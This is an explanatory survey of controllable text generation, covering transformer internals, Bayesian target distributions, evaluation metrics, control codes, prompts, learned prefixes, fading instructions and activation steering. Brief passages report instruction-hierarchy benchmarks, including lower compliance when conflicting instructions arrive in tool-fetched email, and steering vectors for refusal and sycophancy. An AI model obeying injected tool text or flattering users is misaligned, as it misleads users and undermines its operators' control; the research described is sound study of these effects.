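# Controlling the attributes of generated text: input, hidden states and decoding

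## How a language model writes text and where control can enter

Controllable text generation is the task of getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as a cheerful tone, simple wording or a format that a computer program can parse. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of text, and it writes by picking one small piece at a time according to those probabilities. Developers can train the attribute into the model, or leave the trained model as it is and intervene while it writes. An intervention can change the model's input, the numbers the model computes from that input, or the step that picks the next piece of text. Each of these places is called a control point.

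Attributes differ in kind. Sentiment comes in degrees. Readers can disagree about whether a restaurant review is positive, and one late sentence can reverse the whole review. Reading level depends on vocabulary and sentence length throughout a text, and *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a choice among elementary, intermediate and advanced. JSON is a notation for data built from braces, quoted names and values. A parser either accepts a text as JSON or rejects it, and one missing brace is enough for rejection. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls control over formats "hard" and control over sentiment or style "soft".

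### One generation step

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of these networks in the order they run. Suppose such a model has to continue "The soup was". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, each vector has 2,560 entries.

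The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. Because each layer only adds to this state, a vector inserted at layer 10 remains in the sum at all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

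Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies the hidden state of every token by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

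$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

If the head at "was" puts most of its weight on "soup", it adds mostly information about soup to the stream at "was". The feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the two phases of generation that result. In prefill, the model computes the cache for the whole prompt, and in decode, it adds one token at a time. The cache is large. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, put it at 136 KB per token for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They also showed that the cache saves time without adding information, since every key and value is a fixed function of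 a hidden state. When they deleted the cache and recomputed everything, each of six models produced the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache.

Changing a hidden state affects later tokens, because the layers above compute altered keys and values from it, and the model reads these from the cache when it processes those tokens. Someone can also write to the cache directly, using keys and values that no text would have produced.

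After the last layer the model normalises the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three words, with logits of 2 for "cold", 1 for "good" and 0 for "wonderful", their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the logit of "wonderful" would raise its probability to 42%, equal to that of "cold". Apart from the normalisation, the map from the last hidden state to the logits is linear, so adding a fixed vector to that state adds a fixed amount to each logit. Adding a vector at an earlier layer doesn't have this simple effect, because later layers respond to it nonlinearly.

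A decoding procedure then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely one, here "cold". Sampling draws a token at random, usually from a modified distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual modifications. Temperature divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and a temperature of 0.5 would raise "cold" from 67% to 87%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. Setting k = 2 or p = 0.9 would remove "wonderful" and raise "cold" from 67% to 73%.

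The chosen token then joins the input. The model embeds it, runs it through the layers, appends its keys and values to the cache and computes the next set of logits. This repeats until the model picks a token that marks the end of the text. An intervention at one step can therefore affect later steps. If it yields "wonderful", the input at the next step includes "The soup was wonderful", which makes a positive continuation more likely even without further intervention.

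### The distribution that ideal control would sample from

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text $x$. These probabilities make up the base distribution $p(x)$, which describes what the model writes when nothing steers it. Let $p(s \mid x)$ be the probability that text $x$ has attribute $s$. Bayes' rule then gives the target distribution:

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x)\,p(s \mid x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\,p(s \mid x)$$

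Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, explain $Z$ as the probability that a text from the unsteered model has the attribute.

Imagine a model that can write only three restaurant reviews.

| Review | Base probability | Probability of being positive | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a complaint | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
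| B, mild praise | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| C, a rave | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The products sum to $Z = 0.39$. Review C is the most positive, but B gets the largest share of the target because the model was already three times as likely to write B as C. Ideal control in this sense changes the model's original distribution only as much as the attribute requires.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the rule simplifies to setting the probability of every violating text to zero and rescaling the rest, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes. If A were broken JSON and the other two valid, B and C would get 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as before. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) generalizes the definition by replacing $p(s \mid x)$ with any non-negative score.

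Two teams that both aim for "positive sentiment" may have different targets, because the formula doesn't fix $p(s \mid x)$ or the base distribution. In practice, $p(s \mid x)$ usually comes from a trained classifier, so the classifier's mistakes affect the target. Xefteri and colleagues allow the base distribution to include instructions in the prompt or top-p filtering.

Computing the target directly is infeasible for a real model because $Z$ sums over all possible texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Sampling from the target one token at a time requires predicting how each candidate token affects the probability that the finished text has the desired attribute. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) call this the expected attribute probability in *TRACE Back from the Future*.

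### Measuring control

Control accuracy is how often, or how strongly, outputs have the requested attribute. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) measure it as the share of texts that a classifier assigns to the requested class, averaged over three classifiers because classifiers can disagree. If the three label 74, 80 and 86 of 100 reviews as positive, and all were meant to be positive, control accuracy is 80%.

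Fluency is how natural and coherent the text is. Liang and colleagues illustrate a failure with a request for gardening advice and the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which stays on topic and is not English. People or a judge model can rate fluency, but the cheapest measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probabilities it gives to the $n$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

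For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which is usually more natural.

A method that improves accuracy can either improve or worsen perplexity. An and colleagues added a bonus to the logits of tokens typical of the requested class, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On reading level, accuracy was 85%, compared with 37% for a prompt alone, and perplexity was also lower, at 8.9 compared with 12.0. On politeness, accuracy was 77% compared with 57%, but perplexity was higher, at 25.9 compared with 18.6. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, which puts prompting at a disadvantage, so the comparison is better evidence about how the two measures relate than about how well prompting works.

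Overhead is the extra time, memory or computation that control adds. Weng and colleagues report that their decoding method takes about 1.1 times the normal time per token, so a model that normally needs 20 milliseconds per token would need about 22. Prompts also add overhead. At 136 KB per token, a 50-token instruction occupies about 7 MB of Gemma's cache.

None of these measures directly compares a system's outputs with the target distribution. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does:

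$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. If a system always writes review C, its average probability of being positive is 0.9, higher than the target's 0.72. But its divergence from the target is 1.47, compared with 0.52 for the model with no control. A system can therefore score well on control accuracy by writing the same positive review every time. For real models, the exact divergence is as hard to compute as $Z$, which is one reason experiments mostly report accuracy and fluency.

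### The five-module schema of 2020

*Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov, 2020) was an early attempt to sort control methods by where they act. Much of the work it reviewed used recurrent neural networks, which update a hidden vector with each new token. The paper divided generation into five modules, each of which has a rough counterpart in a transformer.

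| Module | In a recurrent network | Nearest counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| External input | The initial state $h_0$ | The prompt's key-value cache |
| Sequential input | The vector fed in at each step | The embedding of the newest token |
| Generator operations | The computation repeated at each step | Attention and feed-forward blocks |
| Output | The vector behind the vocabulary scores | The last hidden state, before the logits |
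| Training objective | The loss function, with decoding strategies | Training, and separately the choice of a token |

The external input shows the style of these methods. An encoder network summarises the source text as a vector $h_e$, and a control vector $s$ stands for the attribute. Hoang, Haffari and Cohn (2016), in *Incorporating Side Information into Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, tried three ways of combining a control vector with the initial state:

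$$h_0 = [h_e; s], \qquad h_0 = h_e + s, \qquad h_0 = \tanh(W_1 h_e + W_2 s + b)$$

Concatenation, the first formula, keeps both vectors intact, but a short $s$ can have little effect beside a long $h_e$, and a longer $s$ makes the network bigger. Addition keeps the size fixed but merges the two vectors. For example, (2, −1) and (0, 3) sum to (2, 2), and the network can't recover the control from that sum. The linear mix uses learned matrices to set the balance between the vectors, and Prabhumoye and colleagues note that it did best in those experiments. They also describe a story generator that subtracts the average representation of the story from $h_e$ and adds that of a personality. This gave a clearer personality than concatenation but preserved the story's meaning less well. Researchers later used similar arithmetic when they added steering vectors to the hidden states of transformers.

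*Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* (2015), which generated reviews one character at a time, notes that a signal entering only at the start would have to persist in the network's state for hundreds of steps. The paper therefore attached the signal to the input at every step, which is control through the sequential input. Prabhumoye and colleagues found neither placement conclusively better.

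The match with transformers is weakest here. A recurrent network overwrites its initial state, whereas a transformer keeps the prompt's keys and values and can attend to them at every step. This removes much of the reason for repeating the signal, but not all of it. Liang and colleagues warn that models can drift from vocabulary instructions as the output grows longer.

Other modules also fit awkwardly. The schema puts attention under output because, in older networks, it supplied context from the source just before the network predicted a word. In a transformer, attention is part of every layer. Decoding strategies appear under the training objective even though, as the paper acknowledges, they play no part in the training loss. The examples of generator operations are recurrent networks with attribute-specific weights or gates, which nobody had yet tried in transformers. A steering vector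 changes the numbers that the operations work on but not the operations themselves, so it fits this module only approximately.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared the techniques through argument and left empirical comparison to future work, as did Goel, Hira and colleagues (2023), who expanded the schema to seven modules, including a separate one for decoding strategies. Lorandi and Belz have since tested 12 systems on the same data with the same classifiers, and most scored worse than their original papers had reported. The systems differ in base model and size as well as in method, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of where control enters.

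### Three places at run time

Later surveys use different categories. Liang and colleagues separate training from inference, and divide inference into prompt engineering, manipulation of the latent space (the hidden states) and intervention at decoding time. Wang and colleagues use the same three categories. The categories changed because people now use language models differently. In 2020 a researcher often designed and trained a network around the attribute, and could change any part of it. Someone who starts from a finished model with fixed weights can change only its input, its hidden states or how it picks tokens. External and sequential input merge into one category because both now mean putting something into the context.

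Training happens before the model reads the user's prompt. It adjusts the embedding, attention, feed-forward and unembedding matrices until the model's outputs score well on some objective. This changes the base distribution, and generation then runs as usual with no extra work per token. However, each new attribute requires data and computation, and Weng and colleagues add that changing the weights can harm the model's general fluency and diversity. A method that acts at run time needs some advantage over training to be worth using.

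Researchers classify some control methods differently. Prefix tuning learns a set of vectors in advance and places them before the text, while the model's own weights stay frozen. An and colleagues class it as training, while Liang and colleagues class it as prompting. The Plug and Play Language Model, a 2019 method that uses a small classifier to guide a frozen model, counts as hidden-state steering for An and colleagues and as a decoding method for Liang and colleagues. Classifying methods by where the control signal enters during generation, regardless of how it was produced, resolves most of the disagreement. Prefix tuning then belongs with the input methods, and the Plug and Play model belongs with the hidden-state methods because it edits hidden states as it generates text.

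## Control through the input: control codes, prompts and learned prefixes

A model conditions each token on everything in its context, so the simplest way to request an attribute is to put something in front of the text. This can be a label used in training, a request in ordinary language, or a set of learned vectors that do not correspond to words. In each case, the added input influences later tokens through attention to its cached keys and values.

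### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, and began every training sequence with a label for its source. An Amazon review began with the code "Reviews", for example, and an encyclopedia article with "Wikipedia". The training objective was the usual one, with the code $c$ added to the context:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

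This formula has no term for style, but training teaches the model to associate each code with the features that distinguish its texts, because those associations improve its predictions. For example, a sequence labelled "Reviews" is more likely than others to contain a star rating. Given the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene with a screaming woman and a spider under the code "Horror", and a customer's praise with a rating of 4.0 under "Reviews". A second code could narrow the first. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Invented web addresses also worked as codes. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, CTRL named the president as Bush, Obama or Trump depending on the year in the address.

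A control code stands for a source of text, which is rarely the same as the attribute a user wants. Someone who uses the five-star code to get cheerful text gets a cheerful customer writing about a purchase, because five-star reviews share a subject as well as a tone. CTRL's essay on anarchism, generated with the code "Books", had line breaks in the middle of sentences, as plain-text copies of old books do. When Keskar and colleagues combined a diet forum's code with one for translation, the output ran to several coherent lines. That layout came from the diet forum, since the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. Cultural associations carry over too. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the codes "Opinion" and "Thought" to one Reddit forum each, so an "opinion" from CTRL resembles what people post on a debating forum.

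CTRL had around 50 control codes, and the list was fixed once training ended. When *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL as a baseline on seven topics, two of them, military and space, had no matching code.

### Instructions and examples

Prompts in ordinary language are not limited to a fixed list of codes, but early models made poor use of them. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, report that GPT-2 and BART, both from 2019, failed when given instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence". GPT-3 was the only exception they found. A model trained on raw text continues that text, so it may follow "Describe the restaurant in simple words" with another worksheet exercise instead of a description.

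Instruction training corrects this by further training the model on requests paired with suitable responses, so that it learns what kind of response follows a given request. The requests work like CTRL's labels, except that they are sentences. Because new sentences are made of familiar words, the model can often follow requests that were not in its training data.

How well a model follows a prompt depends partly on which attributes its training covered. In *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had already had general instruction training, on about 10,000 synthetic examples per type of attribute. Updating all the weights raised its accuracy on required keywords from 58.5% to 73.8%, while its accuracy on topic rose only two points from 91.2%.

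A prompt can also show the attribute instead of naming it. In a few-shot prompt, the user supplies several texts that have the attribute, and the model writes the next one. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over its pretraining data, and a prompt as evidence about which part of that data the current text resembles.

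Suppose a model has seen two kinds of lists of restaurant reviews. In nine lists out of ten, half the reviews are positive, and in the tenth all of them are. Three positive reviews in the prompt have a likelihood of 1/8 under the mixed kind and 1 under the other, so the probability of an all-positive list rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{8}} = 47\%$$

The probability that the next review is positive rises from 55% to 74%, and with six examples it reaches 94%. The same arithmetic applies to anything else the examples have in common. If all six reviews are short and about soup, the model also becomes more likely to write something short about soup. Varying the examples in every respect except the attribute reduces this side effect.

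### Learned prefixes

Both kinds of prompt require someone to find words or examples that work. A computer can search for better input automatically, but the search is hard because words are discrete. Gradient descent can instead adjust input vectors directly, because they are continuous.

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed learned vectors before the embeddings of the input text. In this method, called prompt tuning, the vectors start as random values or as the embeddings of real words. Gradients flow back through the whole network, but training changes only the added vectors, to make the desired output more probable. For the largest model tested, T5 with 11 billion parameters, five vectors of 4,096 numbers each come to 20,480 trained parameters. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning of this model matched full training on a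 set of language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results. Smaller models fell short of full training, and most needed more than one vector to do well.

In prefix tuning, Li and Liang learned a set of keys and values for every layer, so the prefix acts directly on the upper layers as well as the lower ones. In a network with 24 layers and keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, five prefix positions take 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 parameters. This is close to the 250,000 they report for describing data tables with GPT-2, or about 0.1% of the model. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix and a large feed-forward network that turned it into the prefix, then kept only the prefix. It performed about as well as training the whole model on the table task and slightly worse on summarising news, but better on average when there was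 little training data.

Since the model stays frozen, one copy can serve many prefixes, and a single batch can mix requests that use different ones. For attribute control, a developer might train one prefix on simply worded text and another on positive reviews. As with control codes, each prefix would pick up whatever its training texts have in common.

Every text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made of its token embeddings, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made of the keys and values the model would compute from it. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, point out that some soft prompts have no equivalent text prompt and some prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt. They tried each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single learned vector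 instead, they found 46,812, without exhausting the possibilities.

### The effect on one attention head

Let $P$ be the positions of the prefix and $C$ those of the other text, which will be called the content. A head gives position $j$ the unnormalised weight $e_j = \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})$. Let $Z_P$ and $Z_C$ be the sums of these weights over the two groups. With the prefix present, the head's output is

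$$\text{head}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} e_j v_j + \sum_{j \in C} e_j v_j}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

Multiplying and dividing each sum by its own total splits the output into two ordinary attention outputs:

$$\text{head}_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j \in C} e_j v_j}{Z_C}}_{\text{head}_{\text{old}}} + w\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{j \in P} e_j v_j}{Z_P}}_{\text{head}_{\text{prefix}}}, \qquad w = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + Z_C}$$

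*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma et al., 2021) derived this form and concluded that prefix tuning amounts to editing hidden states. Here $w$ is the share of attention the prefix receives. It depends on the query, so the same prefix can have a large effect at one token and almost none at the next.

Take $w = 0.2$ and the text "The soup was". Suppose that without a prefix the head at "was" gives weights of 0.1 to "The", 0.6 to "soup" and 0.3 to "was". With the prefix these become 0.08, 0.48 and 0.24, and the prefix gets the remaining 0.2. If the old output was (2, −1) and the average of the prefix's values is (0, 4), the new output is

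$$0.8 \times (2, -1) + 0.2 \times (0, 4) = (1.6,\ 0)$$

If the second number tracks sentiment, the prefix has moved it from negative to neutral. Moving it to +1 would take $w = 0.4$, which would also reduce the first number to 1.2, because that number comes entirely from the content. Within a head, strengthening the prefix's signal weakens the signal from the text.

The formula also covers ordinary prompts, with the prompt's tokens as $P$. It compares a layer's output with and without $P$, assuming the content's queries, keys and values are the same in both cases. In a real network, this holds exactly only at the first layer, because the prompt has already changed the content's hidden states in later layers.

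### What a prefix cannot change

In the example, "soup" gets twice the weight of "was" both with and without the prefix. Petrov and colleagues proved that no prefix can change such a ratio within a layer, because a prefix scales down the layer's attention to all the content by the same factor. Training the model's parameters can change the ratio, because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys. A prefix also adds a bias to the layer's output. A prefix with one position always pushes the output towards the same vector, by an amount that depends on the query, and one with $n$ positions pushes it towards some mixture of $n$ vectors.

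A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy. A learned prefix for the same task gave 0%, because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

A second network had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Its training data didn't indicate which task to perform, so without a prefix it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one position raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer works on all four answers in parallel and that the bias selects one. A larger network with the same training could also combine skills, reaching 93% on sorting and then adding one, but it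 reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which required a new skill. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, reached 92% on the counting task with the same number of parameters as a prefix that scored 0%.

Prompting can still control most attributes despite this limit. A large model was trained on cheerful reviews, children's books and JSON files, so a prompt only has to select a way of writing that the model has already learned. Petrov and colleagues expect prompting to fail when the model hasn't learned the skill, as in translation into a language it has never seen. The limit also has an advantage, because a prefix can't erase the model's existing skills.

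Researchers disagree about how far the result extends to large models. The bias from one layer changes the queries and keys of the next, so a prefix can reorder attention in later layers. Petrov and colleagues worked out this effect and judged it weaker than what training can do, but they mostly tested toy networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured attention in deep language models and found that prefixes change its pattern considerably but still perform poorly. They attribute the poor performance to the trade-off in $w$, in which a long prefix crowds out the input and vice versa. When they moved the learned component outside the softmax, so that it no longer shared a fixed total of attention with the input, results improved by an average of 29.4% over prefix tuning in six tests with few training examples. Their version also replaces the prefix with a more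 flexible trained matrix, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to removing the trade-off.

Researchers have proved that some transformers can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) criticizes these proofs for relying on particular weights that training may never produce.

### Instructions that fade

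The share $w$ also depends on how much other text there is. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would get 50/250 = 0.2 of the attention after 200 tokens of text, and 50/2,000 = 0.025 after 1,950 tokens.

Trained heads don't spread attention evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades in small language models. Xiang put two different prompts before the same human-written passage and compared the model's hidden states along the passage, where any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a quarter of the difference remains when the text is ten times as long, whereas a tenth would remain if the difference shrank in proportion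 to the prompt's share under even attention. Mildly increasing the attention scores of the instruction made models follow it better and only slightly raised perplexity, but the models also began to repeat the instruction in their output.

The fading of an instruction's influence is clearest in a passage the model didn't write. When a model writes the text itself, an instruction to be cheerful produces cheerful sentences, which stay in the context and help maintain the tone. A ban on the word "delicious" is not reinforced in this way, because text that obeys the ban looks much like text written without it.

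Models follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models instructions taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns, and checked every reply over 50 turns. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the models were given one instruction at the start, by 38% when they were given three, and by 63% when the three arrived one after another. Replacing the old instruction with a new one brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction in a long context, which suggests that restating an old one should help. However, accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start.

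Single long outputs have the same problem. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked for texts of 500 sections in which 100 had to meet a special requirement, and no model got more than 40 of those right. Dilution is probably not the whole explanation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model can recall a rule correctly and still break it when writing, so the rule may remain available to the model without controlling its output.

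### Competition from defaults and other text

An instruction also has to outweigh what the model would do by default. Lester and colleagues found an extreme case in the original T5, which had learned to fill gaps in text with outputs that always began with a special marker. Learned prompts worked poorly with three of the five model sizes, and on many tasks the middle sizes never produced a valid answer and scored 0%. Training the whole model easily overcomes the tendency to begin with the marker. Chat models have milder defaults, but *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes models that fall back on longer answers or lowercase text when instructions conflict.

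Other text in the context also competes with the instructions. Developers usually put their instructions in a system message ahead of the conversation and expect them to take priority over what the user writes. A model can learn this priority only from training because, as Petrov and colleagues note, the system message, user's message and reply form one sequence. *IHEval* (2025) tested the same formatting rules in different positions. The average score was 85.9 with the rules next to the user's question, 83.5 with the rules in the system message, and 79.6 when an earlier exchange separated the system message from the question. When that exchange contradicted the rules, the score fell as low as 59.5.

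Direct contradictions reduce compliance more. In *Control Illusion* (2025), models followed single formatting rules 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, but when the system and user messages asked for opposite things, most of them obeyed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases. More recent models appear to do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations and found that they followed the system's rule in 84.6% of such conflicts on average. The two benchmarks use different rules and create conflicts differently, so part of the gap may come from the tests. In *IH-Benchmark*, the average fell to 69.6% when the conflicting instruction came from text the model had fetched with a tool, such as an email.

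Instructions can also compete with each other. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. With 80 or more rules, almost no essay obeyed them all. Requiring an essay to obey every rule is a strict test, because a model that obeyed each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all of them 74% of the time with 10 rules and 9% of the time with 80.

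### Wording and degree

Two prompts that mean the same to a person can have different effects on a model. Keskar and colleagues found an early sign of this when they used CTRL and Bayes' rule to find which source best explained a given sentence. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. McCauley and colleagues varied how users asked for something that the system message had forbidden. If the word "example" was banned, one version asked for the word outright and another asked for "a couple of examples". The effect of the phrasing differed between models, as did the benefit of wording the ban more strictly, so a prompt that works on one model needs testing again on the next. Layout seems to matter less, at least when a prompt contains many rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* tested rules in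 four formats, and all four failed by 80 rules.

Words are also a coarse way to set the strength of an attribute. *DIAL* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a short explanation of vaccines, gets two words, and has to rephrase. Asking for "much shorter" may not produce a shorter text than asking for "slightly shorter", and a prompt has no numeric setting like the steering strength in a hidden-state method.

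### What newer models do better

Newer models break fewer instructions. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 660 violations for GPT-5, 812 for o4-mini and 1,061 for DeepSeek R1. The last two are earlier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are older still, sometimes failed even to produce HTML when told to. In McCauley and colleagues' test, overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for the worst configuration to 97.8% for the best.

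Long conversations remain harder. The performance of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the *SEQUOR* test, fell by at most 12% with one instruction over 50 turns, but by 25% with three and 40% when instructions arrived one after another. It is a small, cheap model and the other ten were open-weight, so the strongest systems would probably lose less.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews tests in which researchers kept adding instructions to a prompt. GPT-4.1 got steadily worse and GPT-4o got worse quickly from the start, but the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed almost all the instructions up to a critical number, then deteriorated fast. A developer who tests such a model with only a few instructions would not see the limit.

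## Adding a fixed direction to the hidden states

Activation steering changes the hidden states a model computes from the prompt, without changing the prompt itself. In the simplest version, a developer finds one vector that represents an attribute and adds it to the residual stream as the model generates text.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

Suppose a developer wants positive restaurant reviews. The first step is to collect pairs of texts that match in everything except sentiment, such as "The soup was wonderful" and "The soup was awful". The developer runs each text through the model and records the hidden state at one layer $\ell$, often at the last token, because attention can bring information from the whole text to that position. With $N$ pairs $(x_i^+, x_i^-)$, the steering vector is the difference between the two average states:

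$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i^-)$$

During generation, the developer multiplies this vector by a steering strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the hidden state at the same layer, at chosen token positions $t$:

$$h_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v_\ell$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the text towards the opposite attribute.

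If each hidden state had only two numbers, two positive reviews might give (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their negative versions (3, −2) and (1, 0). The averages are (2, 2) and (2, −1), and the steering vector is their difference, (0, 3). The first number varies between reviews but has the same average in both groups, so it cancels. Adding two-thirds of the vector to a state of (2, −1) gives (2, 1). Unlike a learned prefix, which takes attention away from the text, the addition leaves the first number unchanged.

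The subtraction removes only what the two groups have in common. If the positive reviews are also longer, the vector will push the text towards greater length as well as praise, much as CTRL's five-star code introduced shopping as well as a cheerful tone.

### From one pair to hundreds

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition (ActAdd), which builds a vector from a single pair of prompts. They padded the two prompts to equal length, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference to the hidden states near the start of a new prompt. With a vector made from "Love" and "Hate", the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of outputs that mentioned weddings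 from about 2% to over 90%.

A single pair also captures accidental differences between its two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. The two texts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question followed by different answer letters, so they differed in one token. In Llama 2 13B, the refusal vector raised the average probability of choosing the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86 at strength 1 and lowered it to 0.56 at strength −1. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, worked less well. Adding it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

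Other methods can get a direction from the same recordings. One finds the direction along which the differences between pairs vary most. Another uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split hidden states into many features that are rarely active. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews these options and adopts the difference in means, noting that sparse autoencoders have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

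### Attributes as directions

All these methods assume that a model represents an attribute as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that moving along it increases or decreases the attribute. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds exactly, one vector works for every text.

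Panickssery and colleagues looked for such directions by projecting recorded states onto two dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the states for refusing and complying answers separated into clusters suddenly at layer 10. This separation shows only that the states carry the information, and adding the same direction to the states may not change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that difference-in-means vectors were among the best tools for detecting a concept in text but much worse than prompts at producing it.

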